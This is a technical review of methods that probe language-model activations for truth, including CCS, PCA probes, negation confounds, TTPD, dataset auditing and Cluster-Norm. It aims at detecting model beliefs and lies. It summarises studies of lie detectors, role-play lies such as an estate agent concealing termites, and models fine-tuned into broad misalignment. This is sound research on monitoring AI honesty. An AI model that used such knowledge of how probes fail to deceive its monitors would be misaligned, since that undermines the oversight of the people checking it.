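The experiments on quirky models don't establish why training on all the questions does so much harm, but the earlier experiments suggest a reason. In the full set, the name in the prompt, the difficulty and Bob's answers all vary from question to question, so a probe can pick up any of them, just as it can pick up topic. A training set with only Alice holds the name constant and leaves out the texts in which the model gives Bob's answers. This would also explain why the results on quirky models look so much more encouraging than those on the film reviews, where the distractor was present in every training text.

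A further test supports the idea that unwanted variation is the cause. The researchers replaced the single prompt wording with a mixture of at least ten for each task. On Mistral-7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions fell from 67% of the gap to −1%, and the PCA probe fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses labels, fell only from 87% to 83%. When every text instead had the same outer frame and ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered to 52% and the PCA probe to 64%. With this frame, the PCA probe reached 67% even when trained on all the questions, compared with 35% for the single wording. Giving varied texts a common ending is a simple remedy that needs no labels, although this evidence comes from one model.

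Bob is also an easier case than most characters, because each model had only one unreliable speaker and one task, and a single name determined which answers to give. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that, in most contexts, an ordinary model keeps track of what someone like Jennifer Aniston knows.

### Probes on models that play historical figures

A more recent study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), tested characters that Llama 3.3 70B already knew from its ordinary training. The model played ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. The researchers used probes trained on simple statements labelled true or false. The key test statements were false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through the "luminiferous aether". The researchers scaled the scores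 so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

| Training | Rise in probe score | How often the model defended the claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer process that trains in a character's values and outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

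The bottom row uses different claims because those models did not play historical figures. Its probe score covers false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, and its defence rate covers a wider set of false claims.

The models in the top row identified themselves as the character in 98% of their answers, yet the probe scores barely moved. Prompting alone also changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores. In ordinary role-play, the scores of a probe trained with labels mostly still matched modern facts. Deeper training weakened this separation between the model's answers and the probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it.

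They also trained a probe to distinguish the falsehoods a character would have accepted from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The model's activations thus represented what is true and what the character would endorse as separate features. The truth probe found the first because it was trained on truth labels. The researchers did not test CCS or the PCA probe, which use no labels and would have found whichever feature was more salient.

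## Negated statements and the design of the dataset

A probe trained on truth labels, such as those in the role-play study, learns to detect truth only if the training data separate truth from other features that might match it. Statement polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative ("Paris is in France") or negated ("Paris is not in France"), can be enough to prevent this. A probe fitted to affirmative statements may do no better than chance on negated ones, or may even classify most true negated statements as false.

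### Four statements about Paris

| Statement | True? | Contains "not"? | Do the city and country go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a researcher collects true statements and negates them to get false ones. As in the France examples, every false statement in the training set then contains "not", and no true statement does. A probe that detects "not" fits these labels perfectly, but it gets both statements about Japan wrong because the one with "not" is true and the one without it is false.

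If the training set contains only affirmative statements, "not" never appears, so the probe can't use it. The probe can still track whether the city is in the named country, which also fits the labels perfectly but gives the wrong answer for both negated statements.

A balanced two-by-two dataset contains all four kinds of statement in equal numbers. Each of these shortcuts then matches the labels only half the time, and truth is the only column that matches all of them.

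Adding the negation of every statement to a dataset makes exactly half of the statements true, since a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, but truth can still be correlated with negation. If 90% of the original statements are true, only 10% of the negated ones are, and a probe that detects "not" is right 90% of the time. To remove the correlation, the original statements have to be half true and half false, so the researcher needs labels or a way to write statements that are known to be false, such as replacing the correct country with a wrong one.

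CCS can use a statement and its negation as a contrast pair. Only one text in each pair contains "not", so a probe that detects "not" can satisfy the CCS loss as well as one that detects truth. The appended "Yes" or "No" creates the same problem, and the corresponding remedy here is to centre the affirmative and negated statements separately.

### Low loss and poor accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on negated statements. They first rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probe, a small neural network trained on true and false statements about topics such as animals and chemical elements. They applied it to three late layers of LLaMA 30B. The table gives the range of accuracy over those layers.

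| Topic of the test | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, after training on affirmative ones | Negated statements, after adding some negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that was 82% accurate on affirmative facts and ignored "not" completely would be about 18% accurate on their negations. The actual accuracy of 37–41% suggests that "not" had some effect on the probe's answers, but too little.

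The last column is less damaging than it looks, because the negations added for the test on scientific facts were 550 statements about companies, alongside about 16,000 affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that people can only label clear-cut statements, and that truth will always coincide with some other property in those statements.

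They then trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation, after centring and rescaling the affirmative and negated groups separately.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Only about half of the affirmative statements were true, so the probes in the top two rows had learned to detect negation. The probe in the bottom row had picked up some other feature, which was no more useful than negation for telling true statements from false ones.

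Centring gives affirmative and negated statements the same average activation, so any weighted sum of the numbers in an activation also has the same average in both groups. A linear probe then has almost no way to score nearly every affirmative statement high and nearly every negated one low. But the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could use other differences between the groups, such as which numbers tend to rise and fall together. This makes the result weaker evidence against linear CCS, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similarly poor accuracy with the other settings they tried.

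### Training on statements and their opposites

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* presented the city statements that Marks would use to test for XOR features. The collection also covers Spanish vocabulary and comparisons of numbers, and most of its sets have an opposite. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" becomes "The city of Paris is not in France", and "x is larger than y" becomes "x is smaller than y". Marks and Tegmark read the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop.

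"The Geometry of Truth" suggests "close association" as a feature that could mislead a probe. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without "not", so the association is present in true affirmative statements and in false negated ones. The probability a model assigns to a text follows a similar pattern. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For Spanish vocabulary it was 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false.

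The direction that separates true from false statements can change with depth and model size. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements about cities is opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions become perpendicular in deeper layers and align in still later ones. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are also opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model, but they align in the 70-billion-parameter model.

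If a feature matches truth in one set and falsehood in the other, it can't help a probe trained on both sets fit the labels. Probes trained this way were more accurate on other datasets. For the city statements, most of the gain came from negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither set contains the word "not" and both look quite different from the test statements.

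In the two larger models, CCS trained on these pairs did about as well as probes trained with labels, unlike in Levinstein and Herrmann's test. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes, simpler statements and earlier layers, and any of these could explain the difference.

They also checked whether the model uses the probes' directions. They shifted the activations of false Spanish statements along a probe's direction and measured whether the model then labelled those statements "TRUE", and did the reverse for true ones. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model was as confident in the new label as it is for statements that really have that truth value. The table shows the results for the mass-mean probe, a supervised method whose direction runs from the average false activation to the average true one.

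| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Adding negated statements strengthened the effect for cities. Adding "smaller than" statements sharply weakened it in the 13B model, even though it made the probes more accurate. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. The cause may be the opposite directions in that model, because averaging over both sets would cancel most of the difference between true and false, leaving a short vector and therefore a small shift.

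### One direction for truth and another that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why some probes transfer to negated statements and others don't. They describe the activation of a statement as

μ + τ·G + τ·s·P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and polarity, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector P depends on polarity. Among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along it, but among negated statements, the false ones do, so P encodes the XOR of truth and negation.

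For affirmative statements, the part that depends on truth is τ(G + P), so a probe trained only on them finds the direction G + P. For negated statements, that part is τ(G − P). The probe's score for a true negated statement, measured from the average, is therefore

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

As in the example with Alice's and Bob's statements, the probe still works on negated statements if G is longer than P, is at chance if they are equally long, and gives the wrong answers if P is longer. For example, if G and P are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 4 = 5 and a true negated one scores 1 − 4 = −3.

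Bürger and colleagues label every statement for truth and polarity, then find G and P by least squares, which picks the two vectors that minimise the formula's total squared error. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, G is half the difference between the average true and the average false activation, after centring each topic and polarity separately. P is the same quantity with the truth labels of the negated statements reversed. On balanced data, G therefore points the same way as Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction would after the same centring.

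They tested this on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with six topics, fitting the vectors on five and testing them on the sixth. G accurately separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. P was accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones, as the formula predicts. Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B showed the same structure. Some statements involve only G, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", which the model treats as neither affirmative nor negated.

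Their classifier, TTPD, learns G and then a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It measures how far each statement lies along both directions and multiplies the measurement along G by the square root of the statement's length in tokens, because the truth signal is weaker in long statements. It then fits a logistic regression to the two numbers. The table compares TTPD's accuracy (in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated training runs) with that of CCS and of logistic regression on the full activations.

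| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 82.3 ± 5.6 |
| Statements joined with "and" or "or" | 75.1 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 3.6 |
| Lies in role-play | 95 ± 2 | 79 ± 8 | 73 ± 12 |

All three methods used balanced training data. On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so a labelled probe didn't need the two-direction model once the data were balanced. The two-direction model helped in unfamiliar settings, especially in the last row. For that test, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent who has a reason to hide termites. Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the test excludes the ambiguous half, leaving only 49 lies and 55 truthful replies. The conference slides give a similar accuracy of 93.8%.

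TTPD needs labels for both truth and polarity. Polarity labels are easy to get, because the researchers insert the "not" themselves. Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe need truth labels, and building a balanced dataset for them also requires knowing each statement's polarity. CCS needs only contrast pairs and a way to choose the sign of the direction it finds.

In theory, subtracting one statement in each pair from the other removes P without truth labels. After centring, an affirmative statement lies at τ(G + P). Its negation has the opposite truth value and lies at −τ(G − P). Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2τG. CCS still came 12 points behind the labelled methods on new topics, so something the formula leaves out must have interfered. For example, the effect of "not" may differ from topic to topic, in which case centring all negated statements together would remove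 only its average.

### Does the problem disappear in better models?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the probing method is at fault. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, using the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

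| Model | Topics with better-than-chance results |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat or instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't represent truth consistently across negation, so a better probe would not solve the problem. They also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model, so the probes had not created the truth direction.

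The trend fits the two-direction model if G becomes longer relative to P as models improve. But a threshold of 0.5 is easy to pass, and even Llama-3.1-70B failed on one topic. Failure after affirmative-only training also doesn't prove that a model lacks a general truth direction. LLaMA2-13B failed on two topics here, but Bürger and colleagues found such a direction in its chat version by including negated statements in the training data.

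Models can also represent a negation without using it properly in their answers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores for a right and a wrong answer. The models were right on 92–97% of the prompts without a negation, but on only 45–58% of those with one. But adding the negation still moved the scores towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases.

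Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to later layers that promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they stopped these layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64–69%. These models therefore contain both the association and the negated meaning, and training a probe on affirmative statements doesn't determine which one it uses.

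Bao and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or" when their training data included both affirmative and negated statements. They did worse with "or" on three of the topics, much as CCS did on joined answers from TruthfulQA. The format surrounding a statement matters too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. A truth probe trained on bare factual statements, based on the data of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, could perform poorly on chat conversations, so the researchers made a second version with training data in chat format.

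### Checking consistency on harmful and safe statements

Polarity-Aware CCS tests whether a CCS probe's outputs are coherent when a statement changes to its opposite. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied it to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The method measures whether a probe separates harmful statements from safe ones, such as a stereotype about women from a statement that women are effective leaders. It doesn't measure truth, so a probe could do well by detecting what is socially acceptable to say.

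Each pair contains a safe and a harmful statement, and each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No". Write S(Yes) and S(No) for the probe's outputs on the two safe texts, and H(Yes) and H(No) for the harmful ones. The two metrics are

Polar Consistency = ½[(S(Yes) − H(No))² + (S(No) − H(Yes))²] × sign(S(Yes) − H(Yes)) × sign(H(No) − S(No))

Contradiction Index = S(Yes)·H(Yes) + S(No)·H(No)

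A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so the squared differences should be close to zero. The signs make Polar Consistency negative if the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The top two rows of the table are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formulas.

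| Behaviour of the probe | S(Yes) | S(No) | H(Yes) | H(No) | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement, rejects the harmful one | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Detects only the answer word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

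Polar Consistency is close to zero for a good probe and also for the two useless probes at the bottom, so it is not very informative without the Contradiction Index.

One of the datasets has 625 pairs in which one statement is the negation of the other. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detects only "not" would separate them with about 53% accuracy. A control dataset replaces each "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the negation but keeps an extra token in the same place.

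The probes reached 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. For the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.32. Switching between negated pairs and a set that also included reworded pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes were therefore responding to more than an extra token. Researchers can use these metrics to detect an incoherent probe, but not to repair it.

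### Auditing the wording before training a probe

"Not" can also give away the answers in a dataset that nobody built around negation. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined the current version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. They trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer's wording:

- the number of negation words
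- whether the answer begins with a negation
- the share of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average word length
- the variety of the vocabulary

The classifier had no access to the questions, but it distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUROC was 0.592. The questions in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial.

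This makes earlier probe results on TruthfulQA harder to interpret. Some of CCS's accuracy in the test on joined statements, for example, could come from the wording, since activations encode negation and length as well as truth. The problem is much worse in HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, and the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973. It is nearly absent in BoolQ, where they gave 0.525.

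Namjoo and colleagues also developed Audit-Prune, a method for cleaning such datasets. It scores each pair of answers by how strongly the pair supports the shortcut. For each feature, it checks whether the correct and incorrect answers differ in the same direction as they do in the dataset as a whole. If so, it multiplies the size of the difference by the classifier's weight for that feature and adds the result to the pair's score.

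For example, suppose correct answers generally contain more negations and more words, and the classifier's weights are 1 for negations and 0.2 for length. In one pair, the correct answer is 2 standard deviations higher in negations but 1 lower in length. The score is 1 × 2 = 2, because the length difference goes against the trend and adds nothing.

The program removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats this until the AUROC falls to a chosen limit. It then puts back any removed pairs that don't push the AUROC over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it removed 40% of the data, keeping 476 of the 790 pairs. A stricter limit of 0.51 left 401 pairs. Removing pairs at random left the AUROC at about 0.715.

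To see whether cleaning helps, the team trained linear probes on labelled activations from nine models. They tested the probes on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the wording typical of true ones, and on 131 pairs with natural wording. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine models.

| Training data | Misleading wording | Natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 49% | 63% |
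| 476 random pairs | 43% | 61% |
| 476 cleaned pairs | 59% | 61% |

Cleaning made the probes much harder to mislead and only slightly reduced their accuracy on natural answers. But 59% is still a poor result, so the cleaned data did not produce a reliable truth probe. Audit-Prune also requires labels showing which answers are correct, so it is unsuitable for questions that nobody can answer.

### What researchers can and cannot balance

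For a labelled probe, these results support using equal numbers of true and false statements in each polarity for every topic. Topic matters because Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false city statements after removing both G and P. The activations must therefore contain information about truth that is specific to that topic.

When a probe is trained without labels, balancing a feature in the dataset doesn't stop the probe from picking it up. The words "Banana" and "Shed" appeared equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the probes still sorted the reviews by word, because balancing a feature doesn't make it less salient. Researchers also need to centre the activations of each known group separately.

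The test data should include topics and sentence forms that are absent from the training data, with accuracy reported separately for each group. For example, a probe that is 90% accurate on affirmative statements and 10% accurate on negated ones scores 82% overall if one statement in ten is negated. If half are negated, it scores 50%, which looks like guessing even though the probe is systematically wrong about negations.

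Balancing the dataset requires a list of features, and researchers can only list the ones they have thought of. Even with a complete list, balancing could be impractical, because covering every combination of truth and ten other yes-or-no features takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups of statements.

Some other features cannot be separated from truth with labelled data. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe may learn "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" instead of "true". Including common misconceptions in the dataset can help separate truth from popular belief. To separate truth from scientific opinion, the dataset would need true statements that scientists reject, and nobody could label those reliably.

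## Cluster-Norm: clustering the texts before training the probe

A researcher who knows that half the texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed" can remove the distractor by centring the two halves separately. Cluster-Norm, which Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant for cases where nobody knows which groups the data contain. A clustering program groups the activations, and the researcher then centres each group separately.

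### The algorithm

The method starts from the activations of a set of contrast pairs.

1. Average the two activations of each pair, which gives one point per question.
2. Run a clustering program on these points.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and divide by the standard deviation of the cluster's "Yes" activations. Do the same for the "No" texts.
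4. Train any unsupervised probe, such as CCS or the PCA probe, on the result.

If step 2 put all the questions in one cluster, the procedure would be the same as ordinary centring by answer with rescaling.

Laurito and colleagues clustered the texts with HDBSCAN, which finds groups of closely packed points separated by emptier space. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance, which is useful because someone who doesn't know the distractors can't know how many groups they create. The researchers used the straight-line distance between points and set the minimum cluster size to five.

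HDBSCAN doesn't assign isolated points to any cluster. The scikit-learn version, which the researchers used, gives all these points the same label, so code that simply groups pairs by label will treat the unassigned points as one more cluster.

The researchers used the clusters only in training. On the test data, they used ordinary centring by answer, because they wanted probes that also work on questions outside the training clusters. This makes the test harder because the distractor remains in the test activations, and the probe has to ignore it.

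### What clustering removes and what it leaves

In the formula for the "Banana" and "Shed" texts, the two activations of a pair are

"positive" text: u + w·v + w·x + a·k

"negative" text: −u + w·v − w·x − a·k

Here w and a are 1 or −1 depending on the random word and the right answer, u and v are the effects of the answer word and the random word, x is their interaction, and k is the truth direction. The average of the two activations is simply

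w·v

Averaging the two texts' activations cancels every term that has opposite signs in them, including the truth term. This is meant to prevent the program from sorting the questions by truth, so that the later centring can't erase the truth term. The average keeps the direct effect of the random word, which disappears when a PCA probe subtracts one activation from the other.

The average also keeps everything that depends only on the review, such as the kind of film, so the points scatter around v and −v. If v is long compared with this scatter, the points form one cluster for each word.

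Within the "Banana" cluster, w is always 1. If half the reviews are positive, the terms containing a average out to zero, and the cluster's average activations are u + v + x for "positive" and −u + v − x for "negative". Subtracting these averages from the activations leaves a·k and −a·k. The "Shed" cluster has different averages, but subtracting them leaves the same two terms. The difference between the paired activations is therefore 2a·k in both clusters, whereas ordinary centring leaves 2w·x + 2a·k.

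The table gives these differences for an x of length 3 and a k of length 1, leaving out the rescaling.

| Random word | Right answer | Ordinary centring, along x | Cluster-Norm, along x | Either method, along k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Banana | negative | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Shed | positive | −6 | 0 | 2 |
| Shed | negative | −6 | 0 | −2 |

With Cluster-Norm, the variance along x falls from 36 to zero, so the PCA probe finds truth instead of the random word.

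Another interaction survives the clustering. The random word may also change how the model encodes truth, which adds a·w·y to the "positive" text and subtracts it from the "negative" one. This term cancels out of the pair average, and in a balanced cluster it averages to zero, so centring doesn't touch it. The difference between the activations becomes

2a·(k + w·y)

The direction from false to true is then k + y for "Banana" and k − y for "Shed", much as it differs between affirmative and negated statements. Suppose k and y are perpendicular. If k is longer, the PCA probe finds k and works on both groups. If y is longer, the probe finds y and gives the right answers for one word and the wrong answers for the other, so its overall accuracy is 50%.

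Laurito and colleagues deliberately leave this term in because it is related to truth. Ordinary centring also leaves it in, so Cluster-Norm neither introduces nor solves the problem.

### Results on Mistral-7B

The main tests used Mistral-7B's activations at layer 24 of 32. For each setting, the researchers trained 50 probes on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. They repeated the experiments with random words and with Alice's opinion, both on film reviews. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

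| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary centring | Cluster-Norm | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA probe | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA probe | 68 | 69 | 85 |

In the random-word experiment, Cluster-Norm made two useless probes fairly good, closing 70% of the gap to the ceiling for the PCA probe and 59% for CCS. In a plot of the differences between paired activations, the direction of greatest variance separated the two random words after ordinary centring. After Cluster-Norm, it separated positive from negative reviews instead, as the formula predicts.

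How the researchers treated the test data may explain part of the remaining gap for CCS. If Cluster-Norm removes all variation along x from the training data, training can't change the probe's weight in that direction, so the weight keeps its random starting value. The test data still varies along x, so this leftover weight lets the random word influence the predictions. In the example above, the probe would sort by the word again if its weight along x were more than a third of its weight along k. The PCA probe doesn't have this problem, because it gives no weight to a direction without variance in the training data. The researchers did not test this explanation.

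On prompts that included Alice's opinion, Cluster-Norm raised CCS's accuracy by 21 points, bringing it closer to its accuracy on prompts without Alice. The PCA probe gained only one point. It was already well above chance, so her opinion can't have dominated it, but it stayed 16 points below the ceiling.

Some other feature must have made the PCA probe perform worse. This is also a guess, but the feature could be one that varies a lot between texts without being opposite in the two texts of a pair, as Schouten and Bloem suspected when their PCA probes failed at the full stop. That would explain why CCS did better here, since CCS penalises such a direction and the PCA probe doesn't.

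The experiment with the anti-capitalist version of Alice couldn't show whether Cluster-Norm helps, because most probes had already ignored her views with ordinary centring.

### Prompt wording and other models

Cluster-Norm made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording. On CommonClaim, the PCA probe's accuracy with the default, literal and professor prompts stayed the same to the nearest percentage point, and the CCS probe's changed by at most one point.

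Laurito and colleagues had expected this, since each prompt adds the same words to every question and so creates no groups to separate. They included the test to show the limits of the method, which can filter out a distractor but can't tell a model's own knowledge from that of a character the model is simulating. The extra step at least did no harm on this dataset.

With the default prompt, the PCA probe still scored 15 points below the supervised ceiling after Cluster-Norm. If another feature was competing with truth there, Cluster-Norm did not remove it.

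The researchers repeated the two film-review experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 Mini and Pythia-6.9B, taking activations at four depths in each model. Cluster-Norm usually beat ordinary centring in the experiment with random words. It also tended to do better in the experiment with Alice's opinion, but by a smaller margin, partly because her opinion had disrupted the probe less to begin with.

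Phi-2 was the exception. Three-quarters of the way through its layers, probes trained with Cluster-Norm did worse on the opinion prompts than probes trained with ordinary centring. The researchers suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but they did not investigate how lower capability would make Cluster-Norm harmful.

### When the pair average gives away the answer

Cluster-Norm depends on the assumption that the pair average contains no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a possible limitation and write that it "seems to be the case in practice" but may need more study.

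The formula shows where the assumption could break. Averaging hides which of the two texts is true, but it doesn't necessarily hide which answer is right. By the time the model reaches the answer word, it has processed the whole review, so both activations may encode that the review is positive, whatever answer follows. This adds the same term, a·m, to both texts. The pair average becomes

w·v + a·m

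If m is long enough, the program will put positive and negative reviews into separate clusters. Every question in a cluster then has the same right answer, so the cluster's average activation contains the whole truth term, and subtracting that average removes the term.

This evidently did not happen on a large scale in the film-review experiments, or the probes could not have reached 77% and 81%. The risk may be greater with more capable models, which are more likely to work out the answer before reading the answer word.

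### Clusters with unbalanced answers

Cluster-Norm can also remove the truth signal if the clusters follow something harmless, such as topic, that correlates with the right answer. Canavan and colleagues point out that centring works badly when most of the right answers are the same. Because Cluster-Norm centres each cluster separately, this problem can arise within any cluster, even if the dataset as a whole is perfectly balanced.

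Suppose a dataset has 100 questions about animals and 100 about prime numbers. "Yes" is the correct answer to 90 of the animal questions and 10 of the prime-number questions, so it is correct for half of the 200. The program puts each topic in its own cluster. As before, truth contributes 1 to a true text and −1 to a false one, and the table leaves out rescaling.

| Topic | Right answer | Questions | Difference after ordinary centring | Difference after Cluster-Norm |
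|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Yes | 90 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Animals | No | 10 | −2 | −3.6 |
| Prime numbers | Yes | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Prime numbers | No | 90 | −2 | −0.4 |

After ordinary centring, the variance along the truth direction is 4. After Cluster-Norm it is 1.44, and 180 of the 200 questions lie close to the boundary between "Yes" and "No".

If a second distractor varies within each topic and has a variance of 2, the PCA probe picks up truth before clustering but the distractor afterwards, so Cluster-Norm causes the failure it is supposed to prevent.

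Rescaling would probably not repair the damage, because it adjusts each of the thousands of numbers in an activation separately, and truth usually accounts for only a small part of the variation in any one of them.

Small clusters can become unbalanced by chance. If each answer is equally likely to be right, there is a 6% chance that all five pairs in a cluster of five have the same right answer, which erases truth from that cluster. There is a 31% chance that they split four to one, which leaves 64% of the truth variance. On average, a cluster of five keeps 80% of the truth variance and a cluster of 50 keeps 98%, so a larger minimum cluster size would be safer if the data contain only a few groups.

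Imbalance may sometimes have a milder effect than these calculations suggest, as it did for the probes trained only on wrong maths solutions.

A researcher who knows the answers to some of the questions can count how often "Yes" is right in each cluster. For tasks with two candidate answers, putting the candidates in random order balances the clusters without labels, as long as the clusters don't depend on the order.

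### Distractors that don't form clusters

The program looks for the distractor's direct effect, v, but the interaction, x, is what misleads the probe, and x can be long even when v is short.

"Banana" is an easy case because it is the last token, where the researchers read the activation, so v should be very long. A distractor with a short v and a long x would mislead the probe just as badly, but its groups would overlap in the pair averages. The program might then cluster the questions by topic or wording instead. Every cluster would contain both values of the distractor, so centring would not remove x.

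Features that vary by degree are hard to filter out for another reason. Canavan and colleagues suspect that answer length misled their probes on computer commands. If lengths range smoothly from short to long, HDBSCAN has no gap at which to divide them, so it would leave short and long answers in the same cluster, where length can still interact with the answer word.

The number of groups also doubles with each independent yes-or-no distractor. With 1,000 pairs, three distractors make 8 groups of about 125 pairs each. Eight distractors make 256 groups of about 4 pairs each, which is below the minimum cluster size of five.

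### Maths problems with a professor's opinion

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested Cluster-Norm on Llama 3.1 8B, using school maths problems with two candidate solutions. The prompt also mentioned a professor whose answer agreed with one of the two at random. Cluster-Norm "did not appreciably improve" the accuracy of either CCS or the PCA probe over ordinary centring.

For the PCA probe, this matches the one-point gain with Alice's opinion, but for CCS it differs from the 21-point gain on Mistral-7B. The two experiments used different models, tasks and forms of opinion, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the difference. Canavan and colleagues don't explain it, and the explanations below are conjecture.

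The professor's opinion may be hard to see in the pair averages. Alice always says "positive" or "negative", so the film reviews fall into two groups, each sharing a word. The professor gives a number that changes from problem to problem, so the problems form two groups only if the activations encode how that number compares with the two solutions. A model could rely heavily on this comparison when it judges a claim, which would make x long, while the pair averages still differ mainly in the content of the problems.

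HDBSCAN may also have found no clusters. If it labels every pair as isolated and the code treats those pairs as one group, Cluster-Norm becomes ordinary centring and the scores barely change. This could also have happened on CommonClaim, where the PCA probe's scores didn't change. Counting the clusters, which requires no labels, would show whether it did. If there are clusters, comparing them with the professor's choices would show whether they match the intended groups.

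The negative result covers only one distractor. The team did not run Cluster-Norm on its full set of datasets, some of which contain naturally occurring distractors, such as the political leaning of a statement.

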